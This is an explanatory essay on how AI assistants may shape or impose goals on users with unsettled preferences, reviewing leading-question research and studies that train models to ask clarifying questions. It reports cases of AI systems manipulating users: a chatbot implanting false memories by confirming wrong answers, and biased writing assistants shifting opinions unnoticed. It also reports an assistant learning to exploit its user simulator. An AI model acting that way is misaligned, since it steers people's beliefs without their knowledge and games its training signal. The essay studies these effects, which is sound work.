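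Helping a user with an unsettled goal resembles the task that Slovic's colleagues set for people who design surveys about the value of the environment. They wanted designers to act as architects who help people build a view they can defend, "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there". The philosopher Douglas MacLean saw a difficulty in this for doctors, who help construct a patient's preference when they explain the options. He argued that doctors should do this knowingly but without dominating the patient.

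For the café owner, this means finding out what each option would involve. A second branch might take her evenings for two years, while closing on Mondays would cost her a day's takings but not much rent. She needs to compare reasons for and against and be free to change her mind, since people often revise their preferences as they decide (Simon et al., 2007). An assistant that holds her to her first answer for the sake of consistency would be treating an early guess as a commitment.

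Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) argue in *Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding* that how much initiative an assistant should take while a goal is unsettled depends on what the user knows. Some users know which question they need to answer. Others have a constraint in mind that they haven't put into words. Still others haven't realised that something matters at all. The café owner, for example, may never have thought about who would run the first café while she was at the second. She can't ask about that, so an assistant that waits for a request will never help her with it.

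But an assistant that raises such matters can also go too far. Kaur and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from its commitment, which is how consequential its actions are and how hard they are to undo. An agent acts on its own initiative whether it looks up local rents or signs a lease without being asked, but only signing the lease commits the café owner to anything. Their rule is that the less an agent can justifiably claim to understand, the more reversible its actions must be. They also want uncertainty to change what the agent does, instead of appearing as a caveat in its report.

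This position paper includes no experiment and leaves open how an agent could tell how well it understands a situation. The rule is easy to apply to a lease but harder to apply to a suggestion, because even if the assistant deletes a plan for a second branch, the café owner has already read it.

### Assumptions inside questions

A question can change what the person answering it later remembers. For *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, Loftus (1975) showed 150 students a short video of a car accident. She asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn" and asked the others the same question without mentioning a barn. The video showed no barn. A week later, 17.3% of the first group said they had seen one, compared with 2.7% of the second.

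In another experiment, Loftus separated the effect of assuming that something existed from the effect of mentioning it. Some students answered loaded questions, which took for granted things that were not in a film, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" Others answered direct questions, such as "Did you see a school bus?", to which the correct answer was no. A week later, students who had answered the loaded questions said yes to 29.2% of questions about the missing things. The figure was 15.6% after direct questions, nearly double the 8.4% for students who had not heard of the missing things before.

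Wording also changes the numbers people give. The table shows results from Loftus and from an earlier study by Harris that she describes.

| What people estimated | One wording | Average answer | Other wording | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their headaches per week | "frequently" | 2.2 | "occasionally" | 0.7 |
| Other headache products they had tried | "1? 2? 3?" | 3.3 | "1? 5? 10?" | 5.2 |
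| The length of a film | "How long" | 130 minutes | "How short" | 100 minutes |
| Demonstrators in a video, a week later (there were eight) | "the twelve demonstrators" | 8.9 | "the four demonstrators" | 6.4 |

Almost all of these questions had a correct answer, yet people's answers still shifted towards the one the wording implied. The café owner has no correct answer to check her goal against. If the assistant asks, "What's stopping you from opening a second branch?", she will probably list obstacles, and the conversation will turn to removing them, even though she never said she wanted a branch. This is an inference from memory experiments, which can't show how large the effect would be on goals.

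Whether people accept an assumption in a question can depend on who seems to be asking. Dodd and Bradshaw (1980), in *Leading Questions and Memory*, showed 106 students slides of an accident, then asked questions that presupposed four things the slides didn't show. When the questions had no stated source, students later reported seeing an average of 0.94 of the four. When students read that a lawyer for the driver who caused the accident had written the questions, the average was 0.54, close to the 0.43 for students who got neutral questions. An assistant probably seems more like the unattributed questionnaire than the lawyer, since the café owner has no reason to suspect that it favours a second branch.

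A chatbot may even be more persuasive than a questionnaire. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) compared ways of asking witnesses misleading questions. The questions produced false memories in 21.6% of responses with a survey, 26.8% with a scripted chatbot and 36.4% with a chatbot that composed its own replies. A week later, the rate for that last chatbot was 36.8%. It may have had a stronger effect because it confirmed wrong answers, with replies such as "Your answer is correct." Assistants often encourage users' plans in a similar way, and the café owner could easily mistake that encouragement for evidence that a second branch is a good idea.

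McGee (1999), in *Constructive Questions*, analysed conversations between therapists and clients and offers an explanation for why people don't object to the assumption in a question. Clients are busy working out a reply, so they seldom comment on what the question took for granted, and by answering they accept it as common ground. The answer is also their own, drawn from their experience, and the assumption gets harder to challenge as the conversation moves on. When the café owner has listed three obstacles to opening a branch, the branch will feel like her idea. McGee relied on close reading of transcripts and didn't measure how often clients end up with a view they would otherwise have rejected.

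### Lists, first examples and suggested sentences

A list of options affects people's answers even when it assumes nothing false. Pew Research Center describes a poll from after the 2008 US presidential election that asked voters which issue had mattered most to their vote. The economy was chosen by 58% of those who saw it as one of five options, but named by only 35% of those who answered in their own words. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 40% of those who picked the economy from the list would not have brought it up themselves.

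The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser compared answers about the most important thing for children to learn to prepare them for life. When "to think for themselves" was on a list of options, 61.5% chose it, but only 4.6% gave that answer to an open question. Many people may have held this view all along and found it too obvious to mention, so the result doesn't show that the list gave them the idea. If they did already hold it, the open question gave the misleading answer. An assistant faces the same ambiguity when a café owner picks "more time with family" from a menu of four goals. She may have recognised what she wanted, or chosen the option that sounded best.

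Framing also affects some users more than others. Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, found that some choices of a question's form and tone can change how answers relate to people's education. Developers who find that a question's framing has little effect on average could therefore miss a larger effect on some users.

The first example in a conversation may act as an anchor, a starting point from which people don't move far enough. In the headache products example, people who heard "1? 5? 10?" remembered trying more products than those who heard "1? 2? 3?" Similarly, an assistant that asks whether the café owner would like 20, 40 or 60 more seats may get a larger figure than one that suggests 5, 10 or 15. A first draft or business plan may have the same effect, but this is less certain. Some of the 17 artists and hobbyists in a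 study by Liu and colleagues had a similar concern. Participants found guidance on image tools helpful, but many still preferred to experiment on their own because they felt that guidance could limit their creativity.

In experiments, sentences suggested by an AI assistant have changed people's opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant based on GPT-3 that the researchers had set up to favour one side. These participants' posts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned towards that side. GPT-3 is a very old model, but several of the same researchers found the effect again in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Most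 participants didn't notice the bias, and warning them before or after they wrote didn't reduce the shift.

The people in these experiments presumably had some opinion about social media before they started. The café owner has less of an opinion about her future, and if she asks the assistant to help her write down her plans, she will read its sentences while she is deciding what she thinks. But the researchers built their assistants to push in one direction, which an ordinary assistant may not do consistently.

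A frame can also come from the websites an AI agent visits on the user's behalf. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), Cherep, Maes and Singh gave language models choices that included nudges, such as a preselected option or a suggestion. The models followed the nudges much more often than people do, and none of the prompting methods the researchers tried solved the problem. If the café owner sends an agent to compare booking systems, it may recommend the one marked "most popular with growing businesses". A written profile of her preferences would give the agent other information to weigh against the label, but it would not cover whether she wants the business to grow, because she has not decided that yet.

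### The case for supplying a frame

One of the librarians Taylor interviewed redefined visitors' problems to fit the available search strategy, and Taylor remarked that this practice, taken at face value, could redefine librarianship itself. An assistant is good at producing plans, tables and text, so it may similarly turn an open question about somebody's life into a request for a plan. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a plan is the easiest thing for the assistant to produce.

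But the librarian's own account is more sympathetic. He visited the person and discussed, often at a blackboard, how the problem fitted into their work. He changed the approach because the person didn't know what sources existed. Another librarian told Taylor, "My function is to help him decide what it is he wants." People who already knew how to frame their problem would have needed a librarian less.

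An assistant also influences the user when it doesn't ask about her goal. If it silently guesses that the café owner wants to grow and writes a plan on that basis, it imposes that frame without giving her a chance to notice. If it asks her to choose between goals, she will probably give more weight to the most prominent consideration, and if it asks about money, she will probably give more weight to money. Slovic's experiments imply that no way of asking is neutral. Even questions that avoid suggesting answers direct attention to some parts of a situation and away from others.

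Some frames are also good for people. McGee describes a therapist interviewing a young woman diagnosed with schizophrenia. She said she used to be promiscuous but no longer was, and he asked, "What made you decide to change?" The question implied that she had made a decision, which she hadn't said, and invited her to see herself as someone who can direct her own life. McGee regards this as one of the most useful things a question can do. A question about her illness would also have carried an assumption, probably a less helpful one.

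How far an expert frame is justified depends on the question. A clinician's frame suits the woman who feels the room spin when she turns over in bed, because the cause doesn't depend on her preferences. An accountant's frame is equally useful to the café owner for working out whether a second branch could pay its rent, but it is a much weaker guide to whether she should want one. Rutgers uses the term "zone of intervention" for the area where help lets people do what they could not do alone, or could do only with difficulty, and describes help outside it as either intrusive or overwhelming. The café owner can't easily estimate a branch's costs on her own, but she can judge better than any assistant how much she minds missing her children's bedtime.

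### What the safeguards can do

The easiest safeguard is to ask an open question before showing any options, because the café owner can't forget a list once she has seen it. Surveys show that open questions and lists of options get different answers, but not that the open answers are better. Schuman and Presser, as quoted by Rosenfeld Media, write that their results give no strong support for the superiority of open questions, although they think dropping them altogether would be a serious mistake. They recommend comparing the two forms when developing a new question about values. An assistant can do this on a small scale by asking the café owner what, if anything, she would like to be different in a year, and then building its options from her reply.

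Adding "none of these" to a list probably helps less than it seems to. People in the 2008 poll could name an issue that wasn't on the list, and the list still made a large difference. In the image study by Wen and colleagues, participants chose "Other" in fewer than 5% of answers. It takes effort to reject a list and think of something else. The assistant could make this easier by asking what the list leaves out. This is also a leading question, because it assumes the list is incomplete, but it leads users away from the assistant's own suggestions.

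An assistant can keep the user's own words without extra effort. If the café owner says, "I'm sick of being the only one who can open up in the morning," the assistant should put that in its notes rather than "wants to scale operations". Her sentence fits hiring a manager much better than opening a second branch, and the assistant's version hides this. Brennan observed that people readily adopt a computer's vocabulary, which is a reason to expect that keeping the user's words would help, but it doesn't show whether people who keep their own words end up with different goals.

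Showing rival framings follows more directly from the research on constructed preferences. The assistant could ask the café owner to choose between the branch and the Mondays, and then ask how much profit she would give up for the Mondays. If both answers favor the same option, the wording of the question probably isn't determining her choice. If they conflict, she has learned that she is undecided, and the assistant can show her the conflict instead of acting on her latest answer. Slovic reports plenty of evidence that different framings produce different answers, but says little about what people do when they see both.

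Telling people about a possible bias has had mixed results. Dodd and Bradshaw's students mostly ignored false assumptions from a lawyer with a stake in the case, but warnings about biased writing assistants made no difference. Perhaps the students could see what the lawyer wanted them to believe, whereas writers given a general warning don't know which sentences to distrust. The studies also tested different things, memory in one and opinions in the other. If this explanation is right, telling the café owner "I may be biased" would do little to help her. Telling her "I've assumed you want the business to grow, and the rest of this plan depends on that" would help more, because she can see exactly what to reject.

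Such a statement also makes the assumption easier to reverse, as Kaur and colleagues would want. The assistant should be able to remove the assumption and everything it built on it, and the café owner should be able to ask for the plan again without it. This protects her from ending up with a signed lease or a document full of inherited assumptions. It can't undo the effect of reading about the branch first, so the assistant should hold back detailed plans until she has considered more than one option.

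### Telling help from imposition

A reasonable test of a goal is whether the user still endorses it after seeing the alternatives. Before the assistant helps the café owner look for premises, it could show her the best case for each alternative and ask her to explain, in her own words, what she would be giving up and why the branch is worth it. It could ask again a week later. If she loses interest in the branch when she sees how it would affect her evenings, her earlier enthusiasm was probably due in large part to how the subject came up.

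If she still wants the branch, that is reassuring but not conclusive, because she could still want a goal that the assistant supplied. Loftus's students reported the barn a week after a single question about it, presumably sincerely.

The assistant can also change her mind without imposing a goal on her. If it tells her that the lease would make her personally liable for ten years' rent and she drops the idea, it has given her a reason that she can check and would want to know. But if she drops the idea because the assistant mentioned Mondays off first, which she wouldn't count as a reason, it has imposed a goal on her, even if nobody intended it and she is happy with the result.

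Developers can rarely tell from a single conversation which of these happened, but they could find out by comparing many. Suppose 200 café owners ask what to do next. The assistant begins with growth for a random half of them and with free time for the rest, then gives everyone the same facts and alternatives. A week later, someone else asks them all an open question about what they plan to do. If 50% of the first group want a second branch and 30% of the other group do, the difference in opening alone has shifted about 20 in every 100 people toward wanting one, give or take 13. Developers could then repeat the experiment with a safeguard, such as having the assistant start with an open question, and see whether the gap closes.

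A study would also need a group who got the facts without any conversation. An assistant that never suggested anything might show no gap, yet leave half its users as undecided as Kuhlthau's library users were at the end of their searches. The assistant should help more people settle on a goal than would have done so alone, and their choice should not depend on which goal it mentioned first.

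## Training and testing language models to ask better questions

A developer can instruct an assistant to ask the café owner about her situation before giving advice, but the *DiscoverLLM* tests showed that such instructions don't reliably help small models. Developers can instead train the model to ask questions, but the usual training tends to favour answers.

### Why preference training favours an immediate answer

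Developers usually finish training a chatbot by using people's preferences. Annotators read a conversation and rank several possible next replies, and the developer then adjusts the model to make replies like the top-ranked ones more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that the annotators never see how the conversation continues. A complete answer that assumes one meaning of the request can therefore look better than a clarifying question, because the question only helps the user later in the conversation.

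Suppose three annotators compare two replies to "When does the football season start?" Two of them mean American football and one means soccer. The first reply gives the date for American football, and the second is a question about which sport the user means. The first reply wins by two votes to one, because it gives two annotators the date they wanted. But if each annotator could answer the question and see the next reply, the question would satisfy all three, because each would get the right date.

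Zhang and colleagues offer this as a likely explanation for presumptuous answers but don't prove it. It fits research from 2023, cited in *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), that found a negative correlation between RLHF and attempts to ask follow-up questions. Huang, Chen and colleagues, in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, describe the resulting behaviour: when a request is incomplete, models tend to reply passively or ask for narrow clarifications, and so miss knowledge that the user hasn't put into words.

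### From prompting to simulated conversations

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested an early method, called GATE, that didn't change the model's training. They prompted GPT-4 to interview people about their preferences. They recruited 388 people and gave those in the interview groups five minutes each. The interviews covered which articles people wanted to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what counts as a valid email address. Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented borderline cases for the person to judge.

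GPT-4 then predicted each person's decisions on new cases. If it gave a 0.8 probability that someone would want to read an article, it scored 0.8 if they did and 0.2 if they didn't. The interviews often gave it more useful information than a paragraph people wrote about their own preferences, and people found them less effort than writing. The questions also raised considerations people hadn't anticipated. This could be a benefit or the kind of influence that the café owner faces when she hasn't decided what to do next. The test can't distinguish the two. People made their decisions after the interview, so GPT-4 scored just as well for predicting an opinion that a question had changed.

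In STaR-GATE, Andukuri and colleagues trained a model to ask questions by having it talk to invented people. They combined 110 short biographies with 550 everyday requests, such as which wine goes with steak. GPT-4 read each biography and wrote an ideal answer for that person. Mistral 7B, a small model that couldn't see the biography, then questioned another model that played the person. The researchers ran ten conversations for each combination and kept the one that made the ideal answer most probable. They trained Mistral on these conversations, then repeated the process. Deng and colleagues later used a very similar measure to the one that selected the conversations for their customer service clarifier.

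After two rounds of training, the model's answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. Training it on questions alone made it worse at answering, so the researchers had to include answers in the training as well. Giving the model replies from the wrong person also made the ideal answer more probable, but by much less, which means some of the benefit came from information that would have helped almost anyone.

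Zhang and colleagues addressed the annotators' blind spot by simulating the rest of the conversation. They used questions that people had typed into Google, many of which have several defensible answers. For each answer, a model played a user who expected it. A clarifying question's score was the share of these users who ended up with the answer they expected, and a direct answer's score was the share it satisfied immediately. They broke ties in favor of the direct answer to discourage unnecessary questions.

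The researchers tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama 3 scored 24.8 out of 100 when it always answered directly. When it always asked a question first, it scored 31.5. Further training on ordinary preference scores lowered this slightly to 30.9, while training on simulated later turns raised it to 36.5. The other two models also did best with simulated later turns, although ordinary preference scores helped them a little.

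Teaching a model when to ask was harder. A version of Llama 3 that could choose between asking and answering asked 57% of the time and scored 29.1. Llama 2's choices agreed 53.7% of the time with people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous, compared with 52.1% for random choices. The model was better at recognising when its own direct answer would be right.

Clarifying questions also helped with requests that had only one meaning, raising Llama 3's score from 31.2 to 42.9. The researchers took this as a sign that such questions are useful more generally. But the simulated user had seen the expected answer before it replied, and although the researchers removed replies that contained the answer, the remaining replies could still hint at it. For example, if a user asks who wrote a certain song, the model might respond, "Do you mean the singer or the guitarist?" The simulated user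 can choose the guitarist because it has seen the answer, but a real user who knew that would have had no need to ask.

### Learning to recover hidden details

In October 2026, Pranav M R and colleagues published a study that measures how much missing information an assistant recovers. They began with long, human-written descriptions of photographs. A language model split each description into details and wrote a yes-or-no check for each, such as "Is the caution sign weathered?" The researchers kept 479 descriptions with at least 20 details. They hid 1 to 15 details from each, favoring important ones, and had a model turn the rest into a short request.

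One request describes a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a light pole nearby. It leaves out eight details, including the black horse and buggy on the sign and the blue sky behind it. The assistant isn't told how many details are missing. It asks questions, then writes a full description for an image generator. Another model checks this description for each of the eight details, and the reward is the share it finds. If the description includes six of them, the reward is 6/8, or 0.75. The researchers call this share the recovered utility.

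A user simulator, which is a language model playing the user, answers the questions. It has the full description, but its instructions tell it to reveal only what the assistant asks for, one detail at a time. It should also deflect very open questions and say it has no preference where the description is silent. A patient simulator answers every question, while an impatient one may stop at any point. If *B* is the number of questions allowed, the chance that an impatient user stops after at most *b* answers is

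(*b* / *B*)^1.5

With eight questions allowed, about 35% of impatient users stop by the fourth answer and 18% answer all eight. The average is about 5.3 answers.

In training, the assistant, Qwen3-8B, held 32 conversations about each request. The researchers subtracted the average reward for those 32 from each conversation's reward. If the average for the caution sign was 0.5, a conversation that recovered six details scored +0.25 and one that recovered three scored −0.125. The update made everything the assistant wrote in the first conversation more likely, including its private reasoning, and everything in the second less likely. It also made poor questions in good conversations more likely, but over many conversations the useful questions should gain most. Comparing conversations about the same request also keeps easy requests from dominating the training. The two training runs, one with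 each kind of simulator, took roughly 150,000 conversations.

The table shows how many of the hidden details the assistant recovered for 78 new requests. When it could ask questions, it was limited to one per hidden detail. The figure marked "about" is inferred from the study's other results.

| Assistant | No questions allowed | Patient user | Impatient user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.8% | 27.7% | about 28% |
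| Trained with patient users | 13.6% | 78.2% | 69.1% |
| Trained with impatient users | 18.2% | 76.4% | 65.9% |

Before training, asking questions recovered only 13 points more than guessing did. After training with patient users, it recovered about 65 points more. The first column shows that the assistant didn't simply learn to guess what photographs usually contain. The untrained assistant did no worse with impatient users than with patient ones, so its later questions evidently added almost nothing.

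The version of the assistant trained with impatient users did slightly worse than the other version, even when users were impatient, although that training should have taught it to ask its most valuable questions first. Both versions also stopped too soon when they could decide how many questions to ask, and recovered 7 to 13 points less as a result. Training gave them little opportunity to learn when to stop, because it fixed the number of questions and the reward deducted nothing for asking, whereas the value-of-information calculation weighs a question's value against the user's time.

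The researchers also checked whether the assistant was exploiting the simulator. In 667 answers to the version trained with patient users, the simulator volunteered only 1% of the details it revealed. The assistant had asked specifically for only 18%. For the other 81%, it had named a topic, such as the background, and the simulator had filled in the details. Despite the rule about one detail at a time, 31% of answers revealed two or more hidden details. The assistant had apparently learned that broad questions about part of a picture are efficient when whoever answers them has a full description of the picture.

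### The study with 76 people

Pranav M R and colleagues then used the 76-person study mentioned earlier to compare the untrained version with the one trained with patient users. In each of six rounds, a participant saw a photograph, wrote a prompt for it and answered up to 15 questions from the assistant, stopping whenever they liked. The image generator then produced one picture. Participants could look at the photograph throughout, and the researchers offered a bonus for pictures that closely matched it.

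| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity between the final and reference descriptions | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in similarity between the generated picture and the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 8.9 minutes | 7.3 minutes |

Each gain is the improvement over what the participant's first prompt would have produced. The gains were about twice as large with the trained assistant, but it is hard to say how visible the difference was, because a computer model calculated the similarity on a scale with a maximum of 1 and nobody asked people to judge the pictures. The advantage was clearest when participants answered three to five questions. With one answer or none, the two assistants did about equally well, which suggests that the conversation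 caused the improvement.

Participants answered fewer questions, but the questions were about 21 words longer and the answers about 17 words longer, after adjusting for differences between the photographs. They therefore read and wrote more in total but still finished sooner. This may be partly because they spent less time waiting, as the trained assistant generated less than half as much text per round, most of it private reasoning. The researchers caution that the figures don't show whether participants found the task less tiring.

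The untrained assistant asked more yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statue was meant to be Roman or Greek, and people often answered with guesses like "I think maybe gothic revival". The trained assistant more often asked open questions like "What should be included in the background?", which participants could answer by looking at the photograph and listing what was there. This fits the librarians' advice to use open questions, but these questions worked only because the answer was on the screen. If the assistant asked the café owner, "What should be included in the analysis?", she could answer only if she already knew how to find out which dishes lose money.

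### Detecting hidden goals

A user may also leave something out because they think it will happen anyway. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a customer who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule the payment for the end of the month and use a credit card. Instead, the chatbot pays immediately from the current account, which triggers overdraft fees. The request was clear, but it relied on a false belief about what the chatbot would do. This resembles Taylor's compromised need, in which the request also depends on what the person believes about the system.

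Sikes and Sreedharan turned this situation into 500 planning puzzles, with tasks such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. The simulated person had up to six goals but had told the robot only some of them. The person was also wrong about the starting position, so their plan for the robot would not work. The model being tested saw the plan and both the real starting position and the one the person believed in, and had to name all the person's goals. When the researchers asked for the goals directly, none of the models asked a question first. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to ask questions, and another model with the full list of goals answered them.

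The table shows how often each model named every hidden goal without adding false ones. Both experiments used the same final prompt, apart from the added answers.

| Type of puzzle | Gemma 4, no questions | Gemma 4, with answers | Qwen 3.5, no questions | Qwen 3.5, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 18% | 55% | 27% | 35% |
| Making sandwiches | 24% | 32% | 25% | 22% |
| Delivering packages | 32% | 42% | 45% | 45% |
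| Planetary rovers | 29% | 39% | 56% | 52% |
| Satellites | 8% | 9% | 15% | 16% |
| Average | 22% | 35% | 34% | 34% |

Asking questions helped Gemma considerably but made no difference for Qwen on average. One reason is that, after receiving answers, both models more often added goals the person didn't have. Qwen did so in 11% of its lists without questions and about 36% with them. In a real conversation, the user might get things they never wanted.

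The model playing the person was also unreliable. Sometimes it listed all the goals, so the other model didn't have to work them out. At other times it answered that there were no goals beyond those already stated, apparently without taking into account that the other model couldn't see the full list. The results therefore depend on the quality of the answers as well as the questions. Mistral completed the question-and-answer experiment only for the block puzzles, where it improved from 18% to 33%. Llama 3.3 was also tested in the first experiment, but many of its puzzles timed out or didn't fit into its input.

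All of these are open-weight models of moderate size, and Sikes and Sreedharan leave paid models for later work.

### What the simulated users already know

Such a test is easier to interpret when we know what information the people or models answering the questions had.

| Study | Models that asked questions | Who answered | What they had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (GATE) | GPT-4 | People | Their own preferences |
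| Andukuri and colleagues | Mistral 7B | A language model | A biography |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B | A language model | The expected answer |
| Pranav M R and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | A language model, then people | A full description, or the photograph |
| Sikes and Sreedharan | Gemma 4 26B, Qwen 3.5 27B, Mistral Small 24B | A language model | The complete list of goals |

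GPT-4 was among the strongest models in 2023, but none of the later studies in the table trained a frontier model to ask questions or tested the questions it asked. Gulati and colleagues tested larger models, including GPT-5.2, but only on whether and when they asked for missing information. These studies don't show whether a frontier model would need less training to ask well or would be more inclined to answer at once.

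The other problem, which a stronger model would not fix, is that almost all the simulated users had a complete answer to consult. The tests therefore measure how well an assistant recovers something the user left out, not how well it helps someone who can't say what is missing. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge this limit, since real preferences are often uncertain or change. Recovering omissions is still a useful skill, because their participants left out details that were in plain view. If the café owner forgets to mention her promise to her staff, an assistant with this training may well ask about it, but it has had no practice with users who don't know what would solve their problem.

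Such training could make an assistant worse for those users, because it rewards questions that only a well-informed user can answer. The *DiscoverLLM* tests provide some evidence for this. They included CollabLLM, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to ask clarifying questions in conversations with simulated users who had complete goals. With users whose wishes hadn't yet formed, it did slightly worse than the original Llama on all three kinds of task. In technical writing, for example, it brought out 45.8% of their wishes, compared with 49.1% for the original. The differences are small, and the test's design counts against clarifying questions, but CollabLLM's training clearly hadn't prepared it for these users.

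The simulated users in *DiscoverLLM* are harder to help because their wishes form a tree. A user might begin by wanting a poem that includes an animal. Under "animal" is "pet", and under "pet" is "cat". The user can't ask for a cat, or even a pet, until the assistant brings it up. A poem about a dog would make the user realise that they want a pet, and they could then discover that they want a cat. Several near misses can also add up to make the user aware of a wish. In training, the assistant earns one point for each wish it helps the user discover, minus a small penalty for long replies.

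But the researchers built each tree from a finished story, article or drawing, so a complete specification still exists, though the user has only limited access to it. They acknowledge that they model how people discover wishes, not how they construct them, and that the assistant can bring out only wishes the user is already disposed towards. The simulated user never adopts a suggestion from outside the tree, so the simulator can't detect the kind of influence that might lead a real café owner to want a franchise. A developer who rewarded an assistant in the same way for each new wish that a real person expressed would also be rewarding it for giving people wishes they didn't already have.

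### Simulated users who learn

*KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the café owner's situation, because its simulated users begin with partial knowledge and learn during the conversation. The simulator breaks a topic into concepts and records which ones a person must understand before others. A user may be unaware of a concept, struggle with it, be partly familiar with it or know it well. Users can't mention concepts they are unaware of, and they make mistakes with those they struggle with. Users who know little about the surrounding concepts ask vague questions or let the assistant decide what to cover.

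A good explanation raises the user's understanding of a concept by one level, while a passing mention only makes an unaware user aware of it. A user can't fully understand a concept before understanding the ones it depends on, and too much new material at once slows all progress. In one example, a doctor and a patient both ask how to tell that a lymphoma has become more aggressive. The doctor learns from the first reply, but the patient gets nothing from it because it contains too many unfamiliar ideas.

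To test the simulator, Lee and colleagues collected 705 conversations in which people worked on maths problems or questions from specialist fields. They then checked whether the simulator ranked pairs of assistants in the same order as these people's ratings and test results did. Where the ratings or test results showed a clear difference between two assistants, the simulator agreed in 53 of 72 comparisons (74%). For novices it agreed in 23 of 25, but for people with intermediate knowledge of maths it did no better than chance. On the one rating that simpler simulators could also produce, it agreed with people in 17 of 22 comparisons, while the best alternative agreed in 16. It has therefore not yet proved much better than simpler simulators at predicting which assistant people will prefer, though it can suggest why a reply failed.

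The researchers used the simulator to compare nine models, including some at or near the frontier in 2026, such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek V4 taught simulated novices the most but was also among the models that overloaded them most. Across all the models, 65% of the concepts explained to novices were wasted because the novice lacked the background or was already overloaded.

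These results show how well models explain a topic. In KNOWSIM, the question is fixed from the start, and everything the user needs to learn comes from a reference answer to it. If the café owner were one of these users, she would already have asked how to cost a menu. The simulator could test whether the assistant explained portion costs before gross margins, but not whether it realised that she wanted a formula because the café was losing money. The simulated users also never forget anything during a conversation, and they cannot come away from an explanation with a false belief.

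### A test for people who can't say what they need

KNOWSIM's main idea is that a simulated user should be unable to use knowledge they don't have. This would also help test whether assistants find the real need. The developer would give the simulated café owner notes on only what she has seen, such as the new lunch menu, the full tables and the trouble paying suppliers. A separate judge would have the diagnosis, perhaps that two popular lunch dishes cost more to make than they sell for. The simulated owner couldn't reveal this, even by accident, because it wouldn't be in her notes.

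The reward would depend on whether the assistant's final advice dealt with the cause. If the assistant asked "What should the analysis include?", the simulated owner would say "I don't know", but if it asked "What changed before the trouble started?", the owner would mention the lunch menu. The developer would have to make sure that the simulator behaved like a café owner, not a language model that has read accounting textbooks. The developer could check this by asking it trick questions, such as whether it wants contribution margin or fully absorbed cost. A confident answer would show that the simulator was using knowledge the café owner doesn't have.

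The same separation is possible with real people, as long as someone else can find out what they need. A cheap first test could use bicycles that make a strange noise. A mechanic would inspect each bicycle and write down the fault without telling the owner, who would then ask an assistant for help. The owner could ride the bicycle again to answer a question, but would have no picture or list showing the right answer. Some owners would describe a clicking sound. Others would ask how to replace the chain when the trouble was a loose pedal, and some would correctly ask for a new chain. The test needs all three groups, because an assistant that questions every request would waste the third group's time.

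Suppose the researchers randomly gave half of 300 owners an assistant trained to recover missing details, and the other half one trained to ask about what the user has noticed. If the first assistant identified the fault for 30% of owners and the second for 45%, the difference would be 15 points, give or take about 11. The researchers should also report the three groups separately and count how many questions each owner answered. The mechanic could inspect the bicycles again a week later to see whether the advice helped.

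This would test whether an assistant can find a need that its user can't state. For matters of taste, where there is no fault to find, researchers could follow GATE and have the assistant predict which of several new examples the user will choose. Neither method would work for the café owner's decision about a second branch, because no expert can look up what she wants and she has no settled preference to predict. Testing her case would require the comparison of different opening suggestions described earlier.
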